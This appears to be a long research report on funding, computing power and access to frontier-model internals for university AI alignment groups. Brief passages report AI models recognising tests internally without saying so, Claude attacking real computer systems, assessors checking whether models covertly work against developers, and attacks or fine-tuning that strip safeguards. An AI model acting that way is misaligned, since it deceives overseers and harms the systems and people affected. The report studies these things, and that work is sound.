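The Alignment Project rejected at least 740 applications, which would have cost about £333 million to fund at the average grant of £450,000. That figure may overstate how much good research went unfunded. The call welcomed people from any discipline, including those just beginning to explore the subject, so many applicants may have had interesting ideas but no workable plan, or projects that had little to do with alignment. The institute judged relevance and feasibility at the first stage, where it removed about seven in eight applications.

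The same project may also appear in several funders' rejection figures. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, from the AI Security Institute, addresses whether unsuccessful applicants to the institute's two earlier schemes could reuse their applications. If a professor submits one idea to the Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project, it may count as three rejections, even if Schmidt Sciences then funds it.

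The shortlist gives a more realistic idea of unmet demand. It included 41 projects that did not win, which would have cost about £18 million to fund at the average grant. Some of these probably turned out to have serious flaws or were withdrawn, which would lower the amount needed. The amount could also be higher if the first stage rejected good projects because the institute could afford only a limited number. It is impossible to tell without the reviewers' scores.

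Better evidence comes from the money added after the fund's launch. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's contribution increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the institute could fund in that round. At the average grant, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects, and the full £12 million added would pay for about 27. Nearly half of the 60 winners might have missed out if the fund had stayed at £15 million. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its gift as useful, and the institute might have offered smaller grants instead. Even so, this suggests that money was a limit for dozens of projects in that round, though not for hundreds.

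A low number of applications would not prove that researchers had enough money either. A university that can submit only one abstract to AI Forge has to turn down other ideas before the funder sees them, and some professors never apply because they think their chances are poor. The most useful figure for university groups would be the number of academic proposals that reviewers considered worth funding but the programme could not afford. It would also help to know how many of those projects later went ahead with other funding.

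## How much computing university groups have and whether it limits them

In 2024 a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. Four GPUs running all year are enough for many published safety experiments, especially on small open-weight models, but not for studies that train many language models from scratch. They also don't have enough memory to hold the largest open-weight models.

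### The gap with industry

Besiroglu and colleagues used a database of about 650 notable systems to measure who trains large models, which they defined as those in the top quarter of their period by training compute. They excluded models that were notable only for being widely used, because companies can reach large numbers of users more easily. Academic laboratories produced around 65 percent of large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10 percent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers produced around 81 percent. Because companies dominate training, Besiroglu and colleagues are concerned about outside scrutiny of the models. That dominance matters less for safety research that can use a released model.

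The gap in everyday research hardware was smaller. In papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with industry authors reported using hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams. Around 30 percent of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics, while some others had about the same hardware as a university group.

These figures are out of date, and companies have since pulled further ahead. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that companies' share of AI supercomputing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. They found public data on only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, but thought the overall distribution was broadly representative. The largest system they found, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, enough to use as many GPU-hours in 11 minutes as four GPUs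 use in a year.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch AI put Google DeepMind's total between 1 million and 2.5 million, and reported that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

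Most of this computing has nothing to do with safety, so a fairer comparison would use only the part that safety teams receive. Companies rarely publish that figure. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing it had secured by then to alignment over four years. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), an economic model of how a company might divide its chips, assumes a safety share of 5 percent. At that share, OpenAI's safety researchers would have had the equivalent of 85,000 H100s at the end of 2025. That is 425 for each of the roughly 200 safety staff Parmy Olson counted, or about 100 times what a typical academic could use. The true ratio could be much higher or lower, since 5 percent is only an assumption.

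Researchers' own hardware has improved too, though more slowly. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) recorded the GPUs reported in papers at three leading language-processing conferences. The theoretical speed of the median paper's hardware rose almost 14-fold between 2020 and 2025. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year, or more than 140-fold over five years. The comparison is rough, because it sets the median paper against the largest supercomputers and some of the papers had company authors. Still, the figures suggest that academics could do far more in 2025 than in 2020 but had fallen further behind the largest companies.

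### What a typical academic had in 2024

The best-known survey of academic hardware, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), covered only 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. About 60 percent were doctoral students. The survey recruited participants by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, so the sample may not be representative. It asked what hardware one person or project could use, rather than what a whole laboratory owned.

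The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 percent had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chips, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. They relied on their university's machines, which often had queues. One respondent described waits of two to three days, and another said waits grew much longer before conference deadlines. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's computing at three out of five or lower.

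Another problem was that 41 percent could not run one job across GPUs in separate machines. A university might own a hundred GPUs, but a student in this position could use only as many for each job as one machine holds, usually no more than eight.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested the common belief that academics cannot pretrain language models, meaning train them from scratch. They timed a few training steps for several models on different sets of GPUs, then calculated how long a full run would take. Their main example was Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. On four A100s, the previous generation of Nvidia data-centre chip, the run would take 41 days with ordinary settings and 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best combination of techniques for saving time and memory.

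Skill made up for a lack of hardware. Finding the right settings saved about as much time as buying another four GPUs would have. The average memory-saving setting was less than half as fast as the best one, so a group without an experienced engineer could waste much of its computing. This makes it harder to tell a shortage of computing from a shortage of skilled people.

The results were less encouraging for larger models. The 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia would take 170 days to train on four A100s, or 77 days on eight. These estimates cover a single successful run and exclude time for hardware failures and trial runs.

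Published papers suggest that four GPUs was typical. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, though only about one in six stated a number. In Chen and colleagues' data, the hardware for the median paper in 2025 was about as fast as four A100s.

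### Whether computing stopped projects

The Georgetown survey by Gelles and colleagues offers the strongest evidence that computing was not most researchers' main problem. They compiled a list of about 31,000 people in the United States who had published at leading AI conferences or worked in technical jobs at companies. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, mostly in June 2022. About two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities.

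In a survey, 90 percent of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of computing. If the budget for their current project doubled, roughly half would first hire researchers or engineers, and only about a fifth would first buy more or better computing.

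Respondents also said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of computing. Still, 76 percent had changed a project at least sometimes in the previous two years because they had too little computing, but 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason. A lack of computing seems to have reduced the size of experiments more often than it stopped them.

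Academics reported spending less on computing than industry researchers, but they did not report using significantly fewer GPU-hours on their most demanding project. However, an hour on an old GPU provides much less computing power than an hour on a new one. Academics were also more likely to say that their need for computing had grown faster than their access to it.

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) found more frustration among language-processing researchers. The survey received 312 responses from academics and company researchers in July 2021. Of those who gave a number, 62 percent had fewer than eight GPUs. A lack of computing had prevented an experiment important to one of their projects in the past year, according to 57.4 percent of respondents, while 36.2 percent said it had not. Students were the most likely to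 have trouble repeating other people's experiments. Reviewers had asked 30 percent of respondents for experiments they could not afford.

Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in GPU numbers between any two types of employer. The largest differences were between individuals. Fifteen people had about 86 percent of the GPUs respondents reported. Researchers at small companies had few GPUs but reported the least trouble running experiments, presumably because their work needed less computing.

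The two surveys are compatible because they asked different questions. Lee and colleagues asked whether computing had blocked any important experiment, while Gelles and colleagues asked how it compared with other obstacles. More than half of researchers could have been unable to run an important experiment for lack of computing in a given year, even if most would still have preferred another colleague to more GPUs.

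### Why the surveys may understate the problem

Since these two surveys, the models that many safety researchers want to study have become much larger, and AI agents have become a major subject. Chen and colleagues found that papers on agents, code models and language modelling tended to report more powerful hardware than papers on older topics such as grammar and sentiment. An alignment group that went from analysing a small classifier in 2021 to studying agents in 2025 probably needed more computing, even if it had been satisfied with what it had before.

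Academics typically had four GPUs, and papers typically used four. Four may have been enough, or researchers may have avoided questions that needed more.

Besiroglu and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. In the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, a 10 percent rise in the use of words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in the share of papers written only by academics. For language modelling, the fall was 2.76 percent. Academics may have avoided topics that were becoming expensive, but companies could also have published more in those areas without any academics leaving.

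A survey of people still at universities will also miss some of those who needed the most computing, because they have left for companies. Gelles and colleagues found that heavy users of computing were more likely to consider it an important reason to leave academia.

Other biases could exaggerate the problem. People frustrated by queues may be more willing to answer a survey about computing, and almost anyone would accept more free GPUs. The question about doubling the budget is useful here because respondents had to choose between computing and other needs. None of these surveys reported separate results for alignment researchers, whose priorities may differ.

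Citation counts offer a partial check on whether a lack of computing holds research back. Chen and colleagues found that, among papers from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had more than 80 percent of the total computing capacity but no more than 32 percent of the citations. After adjusting for topic, team size and other factors, hardware ten times as powerful was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. Researchers can clearly produce influential work with modest machines, but that work does not answer questions that require more computing. The study also could not measure the computing used by researchers who pay to query a company's model over the internet.

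### What four GPUs can do in a year

Four GPUs running continuously for a year provide 4 × 24 × 365 = 35,040 GPU-hours. In 2024, according to Khandelwal and colleagues, reserving a machine with eight A100s from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, or $1.85 per GPU-hour. At that rate, four A100s would cost about $65,000 a year, roughly half of what an average NSF grant leaves for research annually. Short rentals usually cost more. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the same computing would cost about $105,000.

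Buying was much cheaper than renting for a group that could keep its machines busy. The eight-GPU machine cost less than $200,000, or at most 57 cents per GPU-hour over five years, before electricity and maintenance. Because it counts as equipment, it would also be exempt from overhead on a federal grant. If a university charged the sample budget's 50 percent overhead on cloud rental, a $65,000 rental bill would take about $97,000 from the grant. These costs help explain why so few academics had a cloud budget, but a group that owns four GPUs cannot expand to 32 for a single week of heavy use.

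Small studies of model internals cost almost nothing. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examined models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on a single GPU. Training the probes and taking related measurements each required one pass over 300 to 600 prompts. The initial measurements took about two GPU-hours, or roughly $4 at the A100 rate.

Training small models further is also affordable. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) used about 153 GPU-hours, worth $283. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports 8 to 24 GPU-hours for each main run on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. After peer review, the researchers added experiments, some on a model with 8 billion parameters, that took about 4,200 more GPU-hours, or 44 days on four GPUs. Experiments that reviewers request can therefore need far more computing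 than the original ones.

For a large open-weight model, the number of GPUs available at once can matter more than the total hours. Consider fine-tuning, or further training, a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations

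An A100 can do up to about 310 trillion calculations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, the run takes about 94 GPU-hours and costs $174. Adjusting all the weights in the standard way takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes in total, but four 80-gigabyte A100s have only 320. A common shortcut called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The frozen weights take up about 140 gigabytes, so the job can fit on four A100s and finish in about a day.

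Even this shortcut fails for a trillion-parameter model, a size some open-weight models have reached. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone fill the memory of 25 A100s. Compressing the weights would help, but could alter the behaviour the researchers want to study. Renting four eight-GPU machines for a week would cost about $10,000 at the 2024 rate, or $16,000 at $3 per GPU per hour. Many grants could cover that, but a student with no cloud budget and no way to link the university's machines could not do the experiment.

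University groups can pretrain models only on a small scale. *No Safe Dose* (2026) tested how unsafe pictures in the training data affect what an image generator produces. The researchers trained models from scratch 21 times, varying the data, the software that interprets prompts and other conditions. Their original experiments took about 3,400 GPU-hours on H100s. Khandelwal and colleagues found that an H100 was roughly twice as fast as an A100, so four A100s would need about 71 days. Later experiments took another 2,900 GPU-hours on much faster chips, which could add many months on four A100s.

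The same design would be harder to run with language models. Training a model the size of Pythia-1B takes 1,728 GPU-hours, so 21 runs would take 36,288, slightly more than four GPUs can provide in a year.

| Experiment | A100 GPU-hours | Cost at $1.85 an hour | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial measurements of small models' internals | 2 | $4 | 30 minutes |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model once, with LoRA | 94 | $174 | 1 day |
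| Small alignment training study | 153 | $283 | 1.6 days |
| Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter language model once | 1,728 | $3,200 | 18 days |
| Added experiments on fine-tuning agents | 4,200 | $7,800 | 44 days |
| Pretraining small image models 21 times, with tests | 6,800 | $12,600 | 71 days |
| Pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter language model once | 16,320 | $30,200 | 170 days |
| Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter language model 21 times | 36,288 | $67,100 | 378 days |

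The times in the table are approximate because all GPUs except the H100 are counted as equal to an A100. A typical group can run the first six experiments if it can keep its four GPUs for long enough. The single 6.9-billion-parameter run is possible in principle, but it would take longer than 123 days, the median project length in the survey by Hao and colleagues. The last experiment is impractical, and a typical group cannot pretrain a frontier model.

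Published totals often understate how much computing a project needs. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' own accounts and found that 46 percent had used more GPUs than they reported. Some had left out experiments that did not make it into the final paper. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, unreported preliminary runs for the original experiments used about as much computing as the main runs. Doubling the computing makes little difference to a small internals study, but it would extend a 71-day image experiment to most of an academic year.

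Some university groups have far more than four GPUs. The $2.6 million that Jacob Steinhardt's Berkeley laboratory received for computing would be enough to rent about 53 A100s continuously for three years at the 2024 rate. The 21 language-model runs would take about four weeks on those GPUs instead of more than a year.

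## Access to the internals of frontier models

A professor can solve a shortage of GPUs with a grant, but needs a company's permission to study the internals of its best model. Even Steinhardt's $2.6 million computing grant could not buy a copy of Claude or GPT-6. Companies guard the weights of these models because a rival with a copy could sell the same product without paying the enormous cost of training it. Anyone else with a copy could retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

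### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) matches the common methods of testing AI systems to the access each requires. The table below adapts that scheme and adds example questions an alignment group might ask.

| Access | What the researcher gets | Questions it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text interface | Answers to prompts | Does the model flatter users, break rules or help with dangerous requests? |
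| Output probabilities | How likely the model rated each possible next word | How close did it come to giving a different answer? |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | An adjusted copy that stays on the company's servers | Can a few examples remove its safeguards or bring back hidden abilities? |
| Activations | The numbers that pass between layers | Do its internal states reveal deception that its answers hide? |
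| Weights | A full copy to run, alter and retrain | Which parts of the model cause a behaviour, and what is the worst an attacker could make it do? |
| Training data and intermediate checkpoints | What the model learned from, and saved versions from during training | When did a behaviour appear, and what caused it? |

A group can have one kind of access to a model without others. People who download an open-weight model usually learn little about its training data. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without giving them the weights.

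The deception probe described earlier needs activations, which a company could in principle record and send to the student. However, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared seven companies' main systems in March 2024 and found that only OpenAI and Meta provided anything beyond final outputs. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2. OpenAI gave scores for the five most likely next words, which can't be used to train a probe on activations.

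Finding attacks also takes much less computation with access to the weights. Suppose a researcher wants to alter a picture slightly so that an AI system misreads it. With the weights, one calculation gives the gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the picture would affect the answer. Without them, the simplest method is to change one number at a time and query the system again. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so estimating one gradient this way would take about 150,000 queries. Cleverer methods need fewer, but Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks, which don't use the weights, as inefficient versions of white-box attacks, which do. The advantage is smaller for language models, because text changes by whole words rather than by tiny amounts, and some black-box attacks on them are competitive.

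### The argument that black-box tests are not enough

Casper and colleagues wrote about audits, which are structured tests meant to identify a system's risks, but most of their argument applies to research too. They argue mainly that black-box tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because a model can receive far more prompts than anyone could try.

A model can pass every prompt in a test and still fail often in use. If it fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent once *p* is greater than roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 prompts without a failure, a tester can be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 prompts. But a model that answers a million prompts a day could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones,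 whereas an attacker looks for unusual prompts that make the model fail.

Black-box results can also mislead. A tester cannot tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve these problems, because its explanations often do not match how it reached its answers.

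One example in the paper is a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester might pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. A white-box tester could train a classifier to identify the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model was not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. It would not be proof, since a better classifier might succeed, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

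Several of the paper's authors, including David Krueger, David Bau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead or work in groups that would benefit from more access. But their argument is mostly compatible with the case for black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it shows how the system behaves in practice, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper leaves open the question of when auditors need stronger access.

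Casper and colleagues hoped that a thorough understanding of a model's mechanisms would allow firmer assurances. Anthropic's interpretability team, which has full access to Claude, pursued that aim for years but has shifted towards more immediate safety work, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Access alone evidently did not make full understanding easy, which weakens this part of the argument. But the team shifted partly because it was concerned that black-box monitoring will get worse as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which strengthens the case for access to internals.

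### Companies' reasons for limiting access

While lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The stronger objections to direct access concern leaks, which could reveal trade secrets or help people misuse a model. Casper and colleagues themselves cite evidence of the misuse risk, from studies in which retraining a language model on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of its safeguards.

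Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection. A company could build an interface that runs an outsider's white-box experiments on its own servers and returns only the results. It could bring outsiders into a secure room, as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Or it could rely on contracts and professional rules like those that bind financial auditors. Rival companies regularly try to recruit employees, who may therefore pose a greater risk than auditors.

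Even with these measures, a determined outsider could reconstruct parts of the model from some combinations of weights and activations, so the company would have to check what its interface returned. The paper calls designing an interface that is both flexible and secure an open problem. It is also unclear whether a company could enforce its rules on visitors as firmly as on its staff.

The security objection is therefore strong against handing out the weights but much weaker against admitting a few vetted people to a secure room. The objection to visits becomes somewhat stronger if the aim is to serve a hundred university groups, since each visit would take time from the company's engineers and security staff.

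### A safe harbour for independent testing

Outside researchers could have trouble even with black-box research. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much of the testing that safety researchers do, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account or sue. The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work.

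Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure rules, which would normally include reporting a flaw promptly and keeping the details private for up to 90 days. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise such researchers' accounts and would offer an independent appeal if it did. Universities or a public body could decide who counted as a researcher, which would stop companies from favouring people they liked.

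The promise would not protect researchers from criminal prosecution, for example for generating illegal images. It also would not give anyone access to weights or activations.

The evidence that the rules deterred researchers comes mainly from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these discussions left out people who never started such research, and so may understate the problem. They also report that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Many researchers used Llama models partly because Meta could not cut off a model already running on their own machines.

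OpenAI's policy had protected only conventional security research. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI added "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta also protected security research, but each kept sole discretion to decide whether someone had acted in good faith.

OpenAI's more recent rules concern the outside assessors it works with. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published seven principles, including one that gives it time to fix problems before publication. This resembles the delay in the safe-harbour proposal, but the proposal would protect anyone who followed its rules, including a student unknown to the company.

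### Ways into the laboratories

Two programmes for outsiders that OpenAI announced on November 16, 2026 show how unequal access has become. One offered a huge number of academics ordinary use of its chatbot, and the other let four organisations work inside the company.

OpenAI's academic programme will provide free ChatGPT to up to 200,000 researchers in all fields, according to the company's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. The next round has 50,000 grants, first come, first served, each covering one researcher and up to two collaborators. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (OpenAI, 2026) had earlier reported more than 13,000 applications seeking as many as 65,000 places, and the company held a lottery for the first 10,000. Participants can question frontier models but cannot see their internals. A chat subscription is also poorly suited to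 running thousands of automated prompts, which researchers normally send through a paid programming interface.

The other programme places "embedded assessors" inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on extracts from OpenAI's terms in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

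| Assessor | Task | Access | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; unreleased models, checkpoints and relevant training data | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records from training and monitoring | First phase covers only that run |
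| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and their unedited reasoning | Cannot publish results about internal models |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training | Analysis of models' internals | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire is the only one whose stated task is to analyse models' internals, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

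The other assessors kept some independence. The nonprofit Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it was taking no payment, though OpenAI would cover its computing costs. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

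Critics had expected more because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Anthropic had made a similar pledge earlier. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for such work yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

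None of the four is a university, although Steinhardt is affiliated with both Transluce and Berkeley. A university group might struggle to take part under these terms. A doctoral student needs publishable results for a thesis, but OpenAI might not allow any publication about a model the student had spent weeks studying. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends. A nonprofit can reassign experienced staff to such a project at short notice more easily than a professor can rearrange students' courses and teaching.

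In 2024, Longpre and colleagues listed researcher-access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic but none at Google. They warned that the programmes could favour applicants with connections and often did not notify applicants who had been rejected. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* lists data on how people use Claude, which the company has since released for independent researchers. These data can help people who study AI's effects on society, but they contain no information about the model's activations.

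Outsiders can also write a joint paper with a company's employees, who run the experiments on the closed model. Before its staff moved in, Apollo worked this way with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent models from scheming. Outsiders then depend on the employees' time and the company's willingness to publish.

A fellowship at an AI company does not necessarily give junior researchers access to its best models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, used open-weight models to test whether individual neurons could help detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Another fellow's project, described in *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), improved a method for reading the concepts in a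 model's middle layers, with a public demonstration on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The fellows may have lacked access to Claude's internals, or may have chosen open models so that other people could check their results. Either way, a university group could have used the same models, though without Anthropic's mentors.

Governments offer a less direct route to model internals. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself, but the support it advertised to professors who won Alignment Project grants was cloud credits and advice. AI Forge, the American defence programme, promises universities the use of companies' models. That could mean anything from free queries to work on the weights, and only work on the weights would help a group build a deception probe for a frontier model.

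### Research that outsiders cannot repeat

Full access to Claude's internals allowed Anthropic researchers to train pairs of models that translate its activations into ordinary language (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One model describes the activations in writing, and the other tries to reconstruct them from that description alone. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction, so the description has to preserve much of the information in the activations. Training doesn't directly require the description to be accurate, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods.

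They used the technique to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the model's activations indicated that it was treating a conversation as a test, although its written output did not mention this. A model that can recognise tests may behave better during them, and a black-box tester would see only the good behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and versions of the tool for popular open models. University groups can therefore use the method, but they cannot repeat the examination of Opus 4.6. Outsiders also cannot repeat Anthropic's investigations of incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted. Outsiders can read the company's conclusions, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in how the public understands such incidents.

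### Whether open-weight models are good enough

The main reply to complaints about access is that university groups can download open models nearly as capable as the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach an open model's score on a broad index of abilities. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model scored 368.

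Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI compared models on its own index of abilities, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* considered only cybersecurity, and *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests, some of them private.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
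|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model, broad index | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open model, same index | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026, broad index | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

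Developers may tune open models to do well on public tests, which would explain why the gap is smaller there. If so, the larger gap on private tests is more relevant to a safety group that designs its own experiments. All these figures also leave out unreleased models, which OpenAI's assessors can study but the public cannot.

A lag of a few months makes little difference to many projects. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, the model was 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its level. A project that started then and took 123 days, the median in the survey by Hao and colleagues, would finish 187 days after that closed model. But a project of the same length that used the newest closed model through an interface would still be 123 days out of date by the end. Using the open model adds only about two months, less than even the fastest conferences take to publish a paper.

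Hardware may be a greater obstacle. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, has 1.1 trillion parameters, far too many for a typical academic's four GPUs. Many groups will have to use smaller models that are further behind the frontier.

Open weights alone also don't show how a model was trained. Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models in *Open Language Models* from open-source ones such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers also release training data and code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed everything about its data that a standard definition of open source requires. A group that wants to trace a behaviour to the training data therefore has far fewer models to choose from.

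It is harder to know whether findings from open models also hold for closed ones. The best evidence that some do comes from attacks on language models. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the weights of open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Different models can evidently share weaknesses. But this type of finding is the easiest to transfer, because anyone can check it with a few queries. If an attack fails, the closed model might still be vulnerable to a slightly different one.

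Research methods also seem to transfer well, since Anthropic's tool for describing activations works on both Claude and open models, but particular results may not. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a property this important to safety can change between two models from the same company, a similar test score is weak evidence that an open model from another company shares it.

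Open models are therefore a good substitute for studying how language models work in general and for developing new tools, but a poor one for checking a company's claims about a particular model. To test directly how well findings transfer, researchers could train the deception probe on two models of similar ability, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, using the same prompts, and compare how well it detects unfamiliar kinds of deception in each. A university group could run the Kimi experiment on rented GPUs, but would need Anthropic's authorisation for the one on Claude.

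## Shared computing for academic safety research

A safety experiment often needs many GPUs for a few days and then none for weeks while the researchers study the results. A group that buys enough GPUs for its busiest week leaves most of them idle the rest of the time, but if it buys only enough for an average week, it cannot run its largest experiments. A shared facility lets many groups take turns on the same machines.

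### How pooling works

Suppose 64 groups each need 32 GPUs for one week in eight and none in between. If every group bought its own, they would need 2,048 GPUs in total, although their average demand is only 256. If their busy weeks fall at random, a shared pool of 416 would be enough in about 39 weeks out of 40. With a pool of exactly 256, some groups would have to wait in about two weeks out of five. Real queues are worse because conference deadlines make many groups busy at once.

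Researchers usually have to apply for time on public computing facilities. They describe the project and estimate how many GPU-hours it needs, and the facility grants an allowance. They then submit jobs to a scheduler, which starts each one when enough GPUs are free. NSF's ACCESS programme, which coordinates national computing resources, has several tiers of allowance. According to Allen and Taufer, it approves small requests for first projects quickly and puts large ones through competitive review.

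Researchers who are granted computing time still have to set up their own experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues explain in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) that conventional facilities lend out whole machines, and researchers have to load the model and manage its memory themselves. They also have to split a very large model across several machines. For a group with no engineer, the facility's support staff can matter as much as its chips.

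### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

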